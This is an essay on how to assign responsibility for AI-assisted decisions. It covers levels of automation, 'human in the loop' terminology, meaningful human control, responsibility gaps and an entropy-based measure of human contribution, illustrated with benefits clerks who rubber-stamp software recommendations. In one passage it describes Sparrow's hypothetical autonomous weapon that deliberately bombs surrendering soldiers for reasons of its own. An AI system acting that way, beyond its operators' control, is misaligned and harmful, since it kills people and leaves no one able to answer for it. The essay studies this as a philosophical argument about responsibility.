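# Assigning responsibility by who actually decided, across levels of AI autonomy

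## Responsibility, decisions and levels of automation

Hospitals, banks, welfare offices and armed forces use software that recommends what to do in individual cases, subject to a person's approval. Engineers call such software a decision support system. Rules and job descriptions usually treat the person who approves as the one who decided, which makes that person the *formal decider*. How much that person actually decides varies widely between workplaces.

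Suppose a clerk in a housing benefits office has to sign 400 AI recommendations a day. In an eight-hour day without a break, that leaves 72 seconds for each file. The clerk may reject any recommendation, but has to write a justification for each rejection and not for approvals. The system recommends stopping payments to a tenant whose records it has merged with those of someone with the same name. The clerk signs, the payments stop, and the tenant loses the flat.

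The clerk made this decision on paper, but the signature is a *nominal approval*, or rubber stamp, meaning a sign-off by someone who has the formal authority but does not, or cannot, assess the case. The *locus of decision* is the person, group or system whose selection among options settled the outcome. Here it seems to lie elsewhere, perhaps in the software, perhaps with the managers who bought it and set the daily quota. Can responsibility follow the locus of decision when the signature no longer shows where it is? Can anyone find that locus reliably enough to base rules on it?

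### Four meanings of responsibility

Whether the clerk is "responsible" has no single answer, because the word covers several relations. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated them in a 1967 essay, reprinted a year later in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. His example was a ship's captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost the ship. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. His conduct was responsible for the loss, although he blamed the winter storms. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane, and criminal and civil courts held him responsible. Deborah Johnson, who retells the story in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*, calls Hart's four senses role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility, and treats blameworthiness as a further sense that depends on the others.

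*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the list for AI. It separates moral responsibility from legal liability and drops capacity, because it assumes that the people involved can understand and control what they do. This version suits the clerk's case because nobody doubts the clerk's sanity. It leaves four questions: who caused the harm, who held the role, who is to blame and who is legally liable.

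An actor can count as having caused the harm without being its main cause. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers know as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an actor is a cause if some set of conditions was enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without the actor's contribution. The merged records, the recommendation and the signature were together enough to stop the payments, but would not have been without the signature. So the clerk was a cause, but so was whoever let the system match records by name alone, and the test does not rank them.

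Role responsibility exists before anything goes wrong. The clerk has the duty to review files from the first day in the job. If a software fault had stopped the tenant's payments overnight, before the file reached the clerk's screen, the clerk would still have had that duty but would not have caused the harm. A role can also be a bad one. Porter and colleagues ask that a role be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The clerk's job fails at least the last two of these tests, because a quota of 400 files works against the duty to examine them.

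The clerk deserves blame for the harm only if they had a practical choice about signing, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of some duty or standard of care. A clerk who reads as closely as the quota allows, and whose screen shows no trace of the merged records, has caused the harm but doesn't deserve blame for it. If everyone else in the chain has a similar excuse, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. But a clerk who never opens a file, even on a quiet day, is at fault for all 400 signatures, including the 399 that happened to do no damage.

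Those 399 signatures create no liability, however careless they were, because under Porter and colleagues' scheme liability arises only once an actionable harm has occurred. Liability can also arise without blame. Strict criminal liability, which legislators often use for regulatory offences, requires no guilty state of mind, so a statute could make whoever signs a wrongful stop notice liable for it. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. Johnson goes further and describes strict liability as applying even to people with no causal connection to the event. Her example is a company that sells a defective product despite taking every precaution, but that company did make the product, so vicarious liability illustrates her point better.

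In practice, sanctions tend to fall on whoever was nearest. Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for the human operator who absorbs the legal consequences of a faulty system, often because the operator is the easiest person to sue. The captain of the US destroyer John S. McCain is an example, though the system was not AI. In August 2017 the destroyer collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. DiNapoli (2026) recounts in *The End of the Loop* that the Navy attributed the collision to the crew's mistakes and later charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made those mistakes more likely. According to one news report that DiNapoli cites, nobody who developed or deployed the system has faced any known consequences.

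One objection to sorting responsibility this way comes from Gardner (2008), who holds in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* that Hart gave too much prominence to blame and its consequences. Gardner argues that there is a more basic kind of responsibility, which is the ability to answer for one's conduct by giving reasons, good or bad. The clerk could tell a judge why they signed, by pointing to the quota or the software's record, but if asked why this tenant should have lost the payments, could say only that the system recommended it. Someone who could give reasons for the stoppage itself would be a strong candidate for the locus of decision, but there may be no such person in this office.

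### Stages of a decision and the ten-level scale

A decision also happens in stages, and a designer can automate each one to a different degree. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an option and carrying it out. In the benefits office, software collects the tenant's records from several registers, estimates the chance that the tenant no longer qualifies, and proposes to stop the payments. The clerk acts only at the end of the third stage, by signing the proposal. Software then sends the letter and blocks the transfer.

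The fatal mistake happened at the first stage, when the system merged two people's records. The analysis the clerk received was consistent with the merged data, and the recommendation was consistent with the analysis, so even an attentive clerk with ten minutes to spare could have checked the reasoning and found nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the clerk would have needed access to the original registers and a reason to check them. Control over which option is selected therefore matters less than it appears to when someone or something else has already determined the options and the evidence.

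The degrees of automation come from a scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which describes how an operator and a computer might divide the work of remotely controlling underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Cummings's *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) reprints the ten levels in their later form. The table below paraphrases them and adds what would happen to the tenant if the clerk did nothing.

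| Level | What the computer does | Result if the clerk does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Payments continue |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Payments continue |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Payments continue |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Payments continue |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Payments continue |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time | Payments stop |
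| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Payments stop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Payments stop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer so determines | Payments stop |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the human | Payments stop |

The line between levels 5 and 6 is the important one for assigning responsibility. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes. If the clerk falls ill, none of the 400 stoppages happen at level 5, but all of them happen at level 6. Level 5 also leaves a signed record of who approved each stoppage and when, whereas the absence of a veto at level 6 may mean that the clerk agreed, ran out of time or had left the room. A person can be responsible for an omission, and Porter and colleagues include omissions among the things people answer for, but anyone who blames the clerk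 for failing to veto a stoppage would have to show that the clerk had a real opportunity to do so.

Nominal approval reduces this difference. A clerk who approves everything at level 5 produces the same outcomes as a clerk who vetoes nothing at level 6, and for the tenant, both differ little from level 10. The office in the example has even shifted the default without changing the level, since an approval takes one click and a rejection requires a written justification. The scale doesn't capture these effects because, as Cummings explains, it mainly concerns who has the authority to make the final decision. The clerk has that authority, but whether the clerk ever uses it depends on the workplace, and two offices with identical software at level 5 can differ completely in this respect.

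Critics have also objected to placing human and machine control on a single scale. Cummings notes the complaint that such scales assign each function to either the human or the machine and neglect what the two could do together, though she adds that nobody intended the scales as rigid design criteria. Shneiderman (2020) treats the level of automation and the level of human control as separate dimensions, so a system can be high on both. The benefits office example shows why this is plausible. If the managers cut the quota to 40 files and gave the clerk access to the source registers, the clerk would have much more control while the software did as much as before.

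### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents more often describe the human's position with a metaphor from control engineering. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds it in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Current usage has at least three positions. A human *in the loop* approves each act. A human *on the loop* watches the system and can stop it. When the human is *out of the loop*, the system runs without approval or supervision. Level 5 of the older scale corresponds to a human in the loop, and level 6 corresponds roughly to a human on the loop. Some authors add other positions. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

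*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes humans in the loop from humans on the loop by their causal role. A human in the loop is a necessary link in the chain that normally leads to the outcome. A human on the loop stands outside that chain and can intervene without taking part in every decision. This definition is clearer than most, and it places the clerk in the loop, since no payment stops without a signature. But being in the loop guarantees little about the quality of oversight, and the paper acknowledges that effective monitoring from outside the chain may provide better oversight than a perfunctory presence within it.

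All these terms are ambiguous until somebody specifies which loop they mean. A British training card for defence project teams, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, gives the example of the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, in service since 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target and calculates the intercept. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but out of the loop for the guidance to the target. DiNapoli similarly observes that a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car, but only on the loop for keeping a distance from the car ahead.

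People who define the loop differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same facts. DiNapoli cites James Baker, who argued that a human is always in the loop of an AI system in some manner, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy it. He also cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, who counted a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. In the benefits office, the clerk is in the loop if it covers the handling of a single file, but if it covers the choice of software, its thresholds and the quota, the managers are in it and the clerk is not. An official who assures the public that there is "a human in the loop" could mean either, and the public will probably assume that the person who looked at the file could also have changed the result.

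A second, more damaging defect is that the phrase sets no minimum standard for what the human does. DiNapoli points out that a person who is asleep at the switch, or who presses a button whenever a light comes on, still counts as in the loop. His example is the US Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator authorises the engagement, but has so little time that some writers regard the operator as out of the loop altogether. More time would not always help, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. DiNapoli argues that the Defense Department should replace the loop with "meaningful human control", a standard that concerns how far people actually govern what a system does.

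Medicine, driving and defence each have their own classification scheme. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) sorts medical software by what its output contributes to a clinical decision and by how serious the patient's condition is. The standard SAE J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, according to which parts of the driving task the system performs and which it leaves to a human. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 separates weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention from those that engage only what an operator has selected. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

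## What it takes to be the one who decided

Each of these schemes sorts a system before anyone uses it, and people readily infer from the category who will answer for the results. If the software only recommends, the decision and any blame belong to the person who approves. If it acts alone, they belong to whoever built or deployed it. Written out in full, the inference has three premises:

1. Whoever decides an outcome is responsible for it.
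2. Each outcome has one identifiable decider.
3. A system's level of autonomy shows who that decider is.

If all three are true, the level of autonomy determines who is responsible. "Responsible" here means open to moral praise or blame, not legally liable.

### Deciding and being responsible

A thought experiment counts against the first premise. A captain about to shoot a group of prisoners tells Jim that if he selects one, only that prisoner will die, and if he refuses, all of them will. If Jim selects one, he has decided who dies, but the philosopher Frances Kamm holds that the responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) compare this with the opposite case, a drunk driver who is in no state to decide anything at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because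 of an earlier choice to drink before driving.

A defender of the premise can reply that both cases use "decide" too loosely. The captain settled that a prisoner would die, and Jim settled only which one. The driver did decide, but earlier. More generally, deciding could require the conditions that Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, sets for responsibility: the agent knows the relevant facts, can freely form a decision, and can select from a suitable set of alternatives. On that definition, the premise is hard to dispute. But people can sign without knowing the facts or having an alternative, so a signature would no longer prove that the signer decided, and some other test would have to establish who did.

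### Three reviewers with the same record

Ruth, Colin and Meera work in three benefits offices that use the same software. Each receives a recommendation to stop a tenant's housing payments because the tenant has lived elsewhere for four months. The file contains a letter from the tenant explaining that a parent is ill. Under the rules, a reviewer may continue the payments if the absence is temporary.

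Ruth reads the letter, sees no sign that the tenant plans to return, and approves stopping the payments. Another careful reviewer might have decided against it. Colin has as much time as Ruth but signs without opening the file. Meera wants to read the file, but her office gives her 72 seconds per case and reading it takes ten minutes, so she signs without reading it. Each record contains only a name, a date and the word "approved". When the tenants appeal, they want to know who decided to stop their payments, and why.

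Ruth clearly decided. Colin and Meera did not assess the case, though Colin could have and Meera couldn't. A test of who decided should therefore separate Ruth from the other two. If it is also meant to guide blame, it has to separate Colin from Meera as well.

### Formal authority and counterfactual difference

The simplest test is formal authority. The decider is whoever a rule, contract or job description names, so Ruth, Colin and Meera all pass. This test helps because everyone knows beforehand who will have to answer for a decision, and nobody has to work out what a reviewer was thinking. Proving real deliberation behind every signature would leave an organisation little time for other work.

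The test is only as good as the process that gives people the authority to decide, and that process has become casual. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf and ask the user for approval along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer. The user inherits duties from several older traditions, including preventing harm, as in aviation, and authorising consequential acts, as with autonomous weapons. The user's responses can also be used for further training. A user who clicks "allow" out of habit still supplies training data but does nothing to prevent harm.

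A person can also keep the authority to decide when the system has already shaped their judgment. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews evidence that algorithmic outputs change how decision-makers weigh evidence and how confident they feel. This could be true even of Ruth, who saw the recommendation before she read the letter. An organisation can also pass the test with little effort, because naming a reviewer is enough. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for language about humans in the loop that mainly serves to make a system look good.

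A more demanding test is counterfactual difference, or whether a different judgment by this person would have changed the outcome. If Ruth had concluded that the tenant was coming back, she would have rejected the recommendation and the payments would have continued. The same holds for Colin and Meera, because no payment stops without a signature in any of the three offices, so all three reviewers pass this test too. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* therefore counts any mandatory sign-off as a gate in the causal chain, however routine it has become.

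Meera would no longer pass the test if each rejection required a page of justification that she had no time to write, or if her supervisor reversed every rejection. She should fail in these cases, because rejection is not a real option. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls such choices pseudo-options, because the person only seems able to influence the outcome. But Ruth would also fail if she had the same supervisor, even though she read the file and reached her own view. It seems wrong to say that a conscientious reviewer did not decide merely because someone stood ready to overrule her.

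One way to improve the test is to vary the evidence instead of the judgment, by asking whether the reviewer would still have approved if the tenant's letter had given a date of return. Ruth would not have, but Colin and Meera would, because neither read the letter. This version identifies the person who assessed the case, whatever the supervisor might have done afterwards. It still doesn't distinguish Colin from Meera, because it shows that their approvals didn't depend on the evidence but doesn't show why.

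### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed a test that deals with both problems. They wanted to explain what is required for *meaningful human control*, the demand that humans, not computers, remain in control of, and morally responsible for, decisions to use force. The British organisation Article 36 had introduced that demand into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013 but hadn't explained much about what it required.

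John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, meaning that the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees every reason to go out and help an injured stranger, but cannot, lacks this responsiveness. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from a single mind to a whole arrangement of people and machines, and derive two necessary conditions.

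Under the *tracking* condition, the arrangement must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. They borrow the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have varied with the truth. In the benefits office, tracking would require both of the following:

- If the tenant's absence were temporary, the office would continue the payments.
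- If the tenant had left for good, the office would stop them.

Both have to hold across a range of circumstances, so a run of correct results is not enough. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies very successfully until researchers found that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The software that merged two tenants' records had a similar defect because it tracked names instead of people.

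The *tracing* condition requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

Tracking separates Ruth from Colin and Meera for the same reason the improved counterfactual test does. Tracing then separates Colin from Meera. Colin's approval traces back to his own choice not to open the file, just as the crash traces back to the driver's choice to drink. Meera's approval traces back to whoever set the quota, provided this person knew, or could have known, how it would affect the reviews.

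Both conditions apply to the arrangement as a whole, and the reasons it tracks could be those of designers, managers or legislators rather than the reviewer's. If the managers in Colin's office had tested the software thoroughly and it handled temporary absences well, the office might be under meaningful human control even though Colin's signature added nothing. The test is therefore well suited to finding where a decision was made, because it doesn't assume that the signer made it. It also requires a judgment about which moral reasons are relevant, and the two philosophers accept that people who agree on the condition may disagree about whether a given system meets it.

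### The conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues approach the problem from the reviewer's side. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person has sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the situation.
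- *Self-control*: the person can decide on any course of action open to them and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do what the role requires.

An overseer is effective if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and good intentions. The first three are enough to make someone morally responsible, whatever their intentions.

Ruth meets all four conditions. Meera has self-control and the right intentions but lacks epistemic access, because she couldn't read the file. She may lack causal power too. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to both, and give the extreme case of an override option available for only a split second. On their account, Meera is not responsible for stopping the payments.

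Colin's case exposes a weakness in the definition. He knows nothing about the tenant's situation, so if epistemic access means actual knowledge, he escapes responsibility by not looking. It would be better to take "access" literally. Colin could have opened the file at any time, so he had access, causal power and self-control, and is responsible. He lacked the intention to do his job. Tracing his ignorance back to his own choice also makes him responsible.

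The table below compares how the four tests treat the three reviewers.

| Test | Ruth (checks and agrees) | Colin (signs unread) | Meera (has no time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Decided | Decided | Decided |
| Counterfactual difference | Decided | Decided | Decided, unless rejection is a pseudo-option |
| Tracking and tracing | Outcome tracks the evidence and traces to her | Outcome ignores the evidence and traces to him | Outcome ignores the evidence and traces to whoever set the quota |
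| Effective oversight | Meets all four conditions | Responsible, but lacks fitting intentions | Lacks epistemic access and perhaps causal power |

Only the tests based on control and on effective oversight separate all three. The four oversight conditions show whether a named person was able to decide, but if that person was not, they do not identify anyone else. Tracing does, although it can lead to a manager who never saw the case. Because all three records are the same, an investigator applying either test would also need to know how long the files were open, how often each reviewer disagreed with the software, or what the working day was like.

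There is some evidence that reviewers notice when they have no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen always displayed six possible actions, but an AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the last situation every action led to a crash. Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, and felt they had caused less and known less. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

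A clerk who receives a single recommendation is in much the same position as the participants who had only one selectable action. The experiment measured the feelings of people with no stake in the drone, so it can't establish who was actually responsible. But tracing requires someone who understands that they will be held responsible for the outcome, and a reviewer with only one practicable option may stop seeing it that way. The participants with one selectable action did not compensate by holding the AI's developer more responsible.

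Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to sign-offs in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, which sorts tasks into five tiers by the oversight they need. The last tier contains decisions for which rules require an answerable human signatory, such as medical sign-offs, court rulings and the release of safety-critical engineering. In this tier, a sign-off is a real check only if the designated signer can exercise meaningful control, which requires adequate evidence, enough time and the power to act.

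The requirements for being the one who decided are especially strict about evidence. If two situations leave the same record but differ in the respect that matters, nobody who reads only the record can judge both correctly. For example, a reference to a non-existent paper can look just like a genuine one, and only a search of the literature can tell them apart. Similarly, the clerk whose file contained another person's records could not tell that from the file alone.

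By this standard Meera's signature is invalid. Colin's is harder to fault, because the standard requires that the signer *can* exercise control, and he could. The requirement is therefore more useful for designing a reviewer's job than for catching a reviewer who neglects it. It also doesn't establish who decided, if anyone did, when Meera's approval does not count.

### Many hands and no hands

The premise that each outcome has one identifiable decider fails when several people's decisions led to it. Suppose an engineer chose to have the software flag an absence at four months, a manager set Meera's quota, a director bought the system to save on staff, and Meera signed. Each of them contributed to the tenant's loss, and each can blame the others. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility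 becomes harder to ascribe as a system becomes more complex.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency the pilot should normally defer to the system, but some circumstances justify overriding it. The pilot therefore has a duty to check before take-off that the cockpit will allow a pilot to do what the job demands. The pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for this check, and if one of them was careless, responsibility for an accident may trace back to that person. The designers have a duty to make such checks feasible.

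This earlier duty complicates Meera's excuse. She could not have read the file in 72 seconds, but she could have told her manager that the job was impossible. She bears little of the responsibility if she did so in her first week and nothing changed, but more if she kept signing for three years without objecting.

One reply to the problem of many hands is that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided among people. Sterz and colleagues allow that an overseer and the organisation deploying the system can both be responsible for the same risk, if each had the power, knowledge and self-control. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do. The premise could then be that each outcome has *at least* one decider. This is much more plausible, but with this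 premise we can no longer use a system's level of autonomy to identify one responsible person.

Even the weaker premise is false if some outcomes have no decider. This possibility is the *responsibility gap*, which Matthias introduced in 2004. He argued that for ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do and accepts responsibility for the results, while the manufacturer remains responsible for defects. This division no longer works when a machine continues to learn after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. By then the lift has changed its own program, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted what it would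 do. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

Matthias considers whether a human expert could check each result from a system that diagnoses lung cancer and take responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea because the system is meant for places with no expert available, and if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machines. That last claim goes too far, since a machine can speed up or improve an expert's work without replacing it. But the argument does describe an incentive in Meera's office. The software saves money only if reviewers spend less time on each case than they would without it, so part of the savings comes from reducing the checking that is supposed to justify their responsibility.

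Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, for reasons of its own. He argues that the designers are not to blame, because they built the weapon to act independently, and the commander is not to blame, because he could not control what it did. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished. Blaming the commander anyway would mean holding officers "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Sparrow concludes that such weapons are unethical, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death.

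Sparrow thinks that having a human approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects this safeguard to disappear as the pace of battle makes human operators a disadvantage. The three reviewers suggest that it can fail sooner and less visibly. In Meera's office, approval was still required, but the speed of the work made it a formality.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, answer Sparrow's argument by proposing "blank check" responsibility, which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts in advance for whatever the machine does. That would give the victims someone to address. But agreeing to answer for an outcome is different from deciding it, so the proposal closes the gap by giving up the link between deciding and responsibility. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument as resting on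 incoherent assumptions, and denies that autonomous weapons are morally objectionable in principle.

The case for a gap is strongest for machines like Matthias's lift, whose later behaviour nobody could have foreseen. It is much weaker for the benefits software, because the rule that matched records by name was fixed and someone could have known what it would do to tenants with common names. A gap can still arise there, in a way that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe for the military. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then both understands the weapon and feels answerable for its use. In the benefits office, the vendor's engineer may know about the matching rule and trust the reviewers to catch mistakes, while the manager knows that the office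 is answerable and trusts the software. This gap results from how people organised the work, so training the manager or requiring the vendor to disclose known errors could close it.

### Control exercised in advance

The remaining premise, that a system's level of autonomy shows who decided, fails for Ruth, Colin and Meera. All three work at level 5 of the ten-level scale, where the computer acts only if a human approves, so judging by level gives the same answer for each. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* explains that two people can occupy the same causal position while one judges independently and the other's judgment depends on the machine. A level also applies to a particular process, so a whole system may not have a single level. The paper's example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, chooses its route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency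 too fast for anyone to intervene.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, makes a more radical objection, arguing that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall once it is launched. They can exercise that control beforehand, through restrictions that each rule out some possible outcomes. His example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are not in their fields. The commander can also limit its range and running time, require several sensors to agree before it attacks, and load a list of markings that identify what it must not strike.

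Wood adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between a "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Control depends on humans being in the policy loop. A system is *will-extending* if it carries out a purpose that they have formed and limited in this way. It is *will-offloading* if people let it form the purpose for them, and Wood's main example is decision support software. Someone who just defers to the software's recommendations controls nothing, even if they formally make every choice.

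If Wood is right, judging who was in control by the autonomy level can give the opposite of the correct answer. The commander has control despite being out of the loop, while Colin has none even though he is in it. In the benefits offices, the managers who choose the software, set its thresholds and decide which cases it may handle are most like the commander. A manager who knew that the software confused tenants with the same name could have excluded common surnames, or sent those files to a reviewer with access to the original registers. A manager who did neither would still have had control, but would have used it badly.

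Wood's argument applies only when the people involved act in good faith and understand the system well enough to foresee what it will do. He excludes systems that go on learning after deployment, which are the ones Matthias had in mind when he described the responsibility gap. The two positions are therefore compatible, since control in advance can work for predictable systems and the gap arises with unpredictable ones. Even predictable systems require considerable knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can make the necessary assessments simply because a procedure requires them. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, whose list of what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon includes its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are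 trained.

Wood in turn objects to their tracking condition. If a visitor falls ill, a thermostat set to a comfortable temperature won't respond by heating the room further. Its owner is still in control of it, but was forgetful. This is a good reason not to let people escape responsibility by failing to tell a machine what matters. But it also makes control very easy to have. Wood accepts that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun, so showing that someone had control in this sense may identify whom to blame without showing that anyone took care.

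His contrast between weapons and decision support is also less sharp than he suggests. He anticipates the objection that someone sets the parameters of a recommendation system too, and replies that a commander must think through the whole engagement beforehand, whereas with decision support the machine gives its answer first and the human enters afterwards. That is true of Colin but need not be true of his managers, who could plan the handling of absences as carefully as a commander plans an attack. Whether they control the outcome depends on what they knew and did, not on the type of software. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* adds that setting limits in advance counts as continuing control only if the people who set them can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. A manager who approves the thresholds once and never looks at the results has made a design choice but is no longer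 overseeing the system.

Defenders of autonomy levels can still reply that a level is meant to specify who *ought* to decide, rather than who did in a particular case, and so can create a presumption that the named person decided. At level 5, the office would presume that the reviewer decided and would have to give the reviewer the time, evidence and authority to do so. This premise is more modest and easier to defend, but it supports only a provisional conclusion about responsibility, which facts about the reviewer's working conditions could overturn. The presumption is fair only if the reviewer can produce those facts, and Meera can't do that from a record that contains only a name, a date and the word "approved".

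## Measuring whether a human review was real

Ruth, Colin and Meera left identical records for one tenant. But each signs thousands of files a year, and patterns across many files can reveal things that can't be seen in a single record. Researchers have proposed formulas that use such patterns to calculate a single number for the human's share in the outcome.

### The share of uncertainty left to the human

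One formula comes from two engineers at Tel Aviv University. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. The entropy of an outcome is 0 bits if the outcome is certain and 1 bit if it is as open as the toss of a fair coin. Let Y be the machine's recommendation and Z the action that follows. If a person makes the final choice after seeing the recommendation, the person's responsibility is

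Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z), where H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

H(Z) is an outsider's uncertainty about the outcome before learning anything about the case. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the outsider knows what the machine recommended, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the human. The score is 0 when the recommendation always determines the outcome and 1 when the outcome is independent of the recommendation. The formula measures causal responsibility, not blame.

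Suppose the benefits software recommends stopping payments in half of all cases and continuing them in the other half. A reviewer who reads nothing reverses 2% of the recommendations at random. The outcomes still split evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the outcome matches it with a probability of 0.98, so

H(Z|Y) = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.029 + 0.113 ≈ 0.14.

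This reviewer scores about 0.14. Another reviewer reads every file carefully and finds each time that the software was right. The outcome always matches the recommendation, so that reviewer scores 0, the same as Colin, who signs without reading. Someone who ignored the file and the recommendation and decided by tossing a coin would score 1.

The formula therefore measures how far outcomes depart from the machine's output, whatever the cause. This is evidence of how much difference the reviewer made, but hardly any evidence of how much care they took. A high score could come from judgment, whim or fatigue, and a low score could come from an idle reviewer or an excellent machine.

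The general formula is stricter because it accounts for all the data the software collected, not just its recommendation. If the software had also processed the tenant's letter, and Ruth applied a fixed rule to that letter, her decisions would be predictable from the software's data, and she would score 0 even when she overruled the recommendation. She would score higher only if she used information the software lacked or if its data did not determine her judgment.

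Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final choice to an operator. They assumed the operator is rational and knows how good the machine is. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share fell below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to zero. When the operator and the machine were equally good, the share was 40% to 60% if they were accurate and 60% to 80% if they were not. A rational operator defers to a much better machine, so in this model a very low share results from good judgment.

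The operator's share rose again when the operator and the machine weighted mistakes differently. With a machine three times as good, the share was normally below 10%, but it reached 40% to 50% when the operator's threshold for calling something a target differed from the machine's by a factor of more than ten. A clerk who thinks a wrongful eviction is far worse than an overpayment might contribute in the same way, even with excellent software. The score was the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only stop it, because the operator received the same information in both cases. But the model ignores time pressure, which is a large part of the difference between those two arrangements in practice.

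*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. Participants came fairly close to the model. Its predicted scores correlated strongly with scores computed from their behaviour and with how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it less than they should have, so their share in the outcome was higher than optimal. An employer who rewarded high scores would have rewarded this mistake.

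### Scoring a single case

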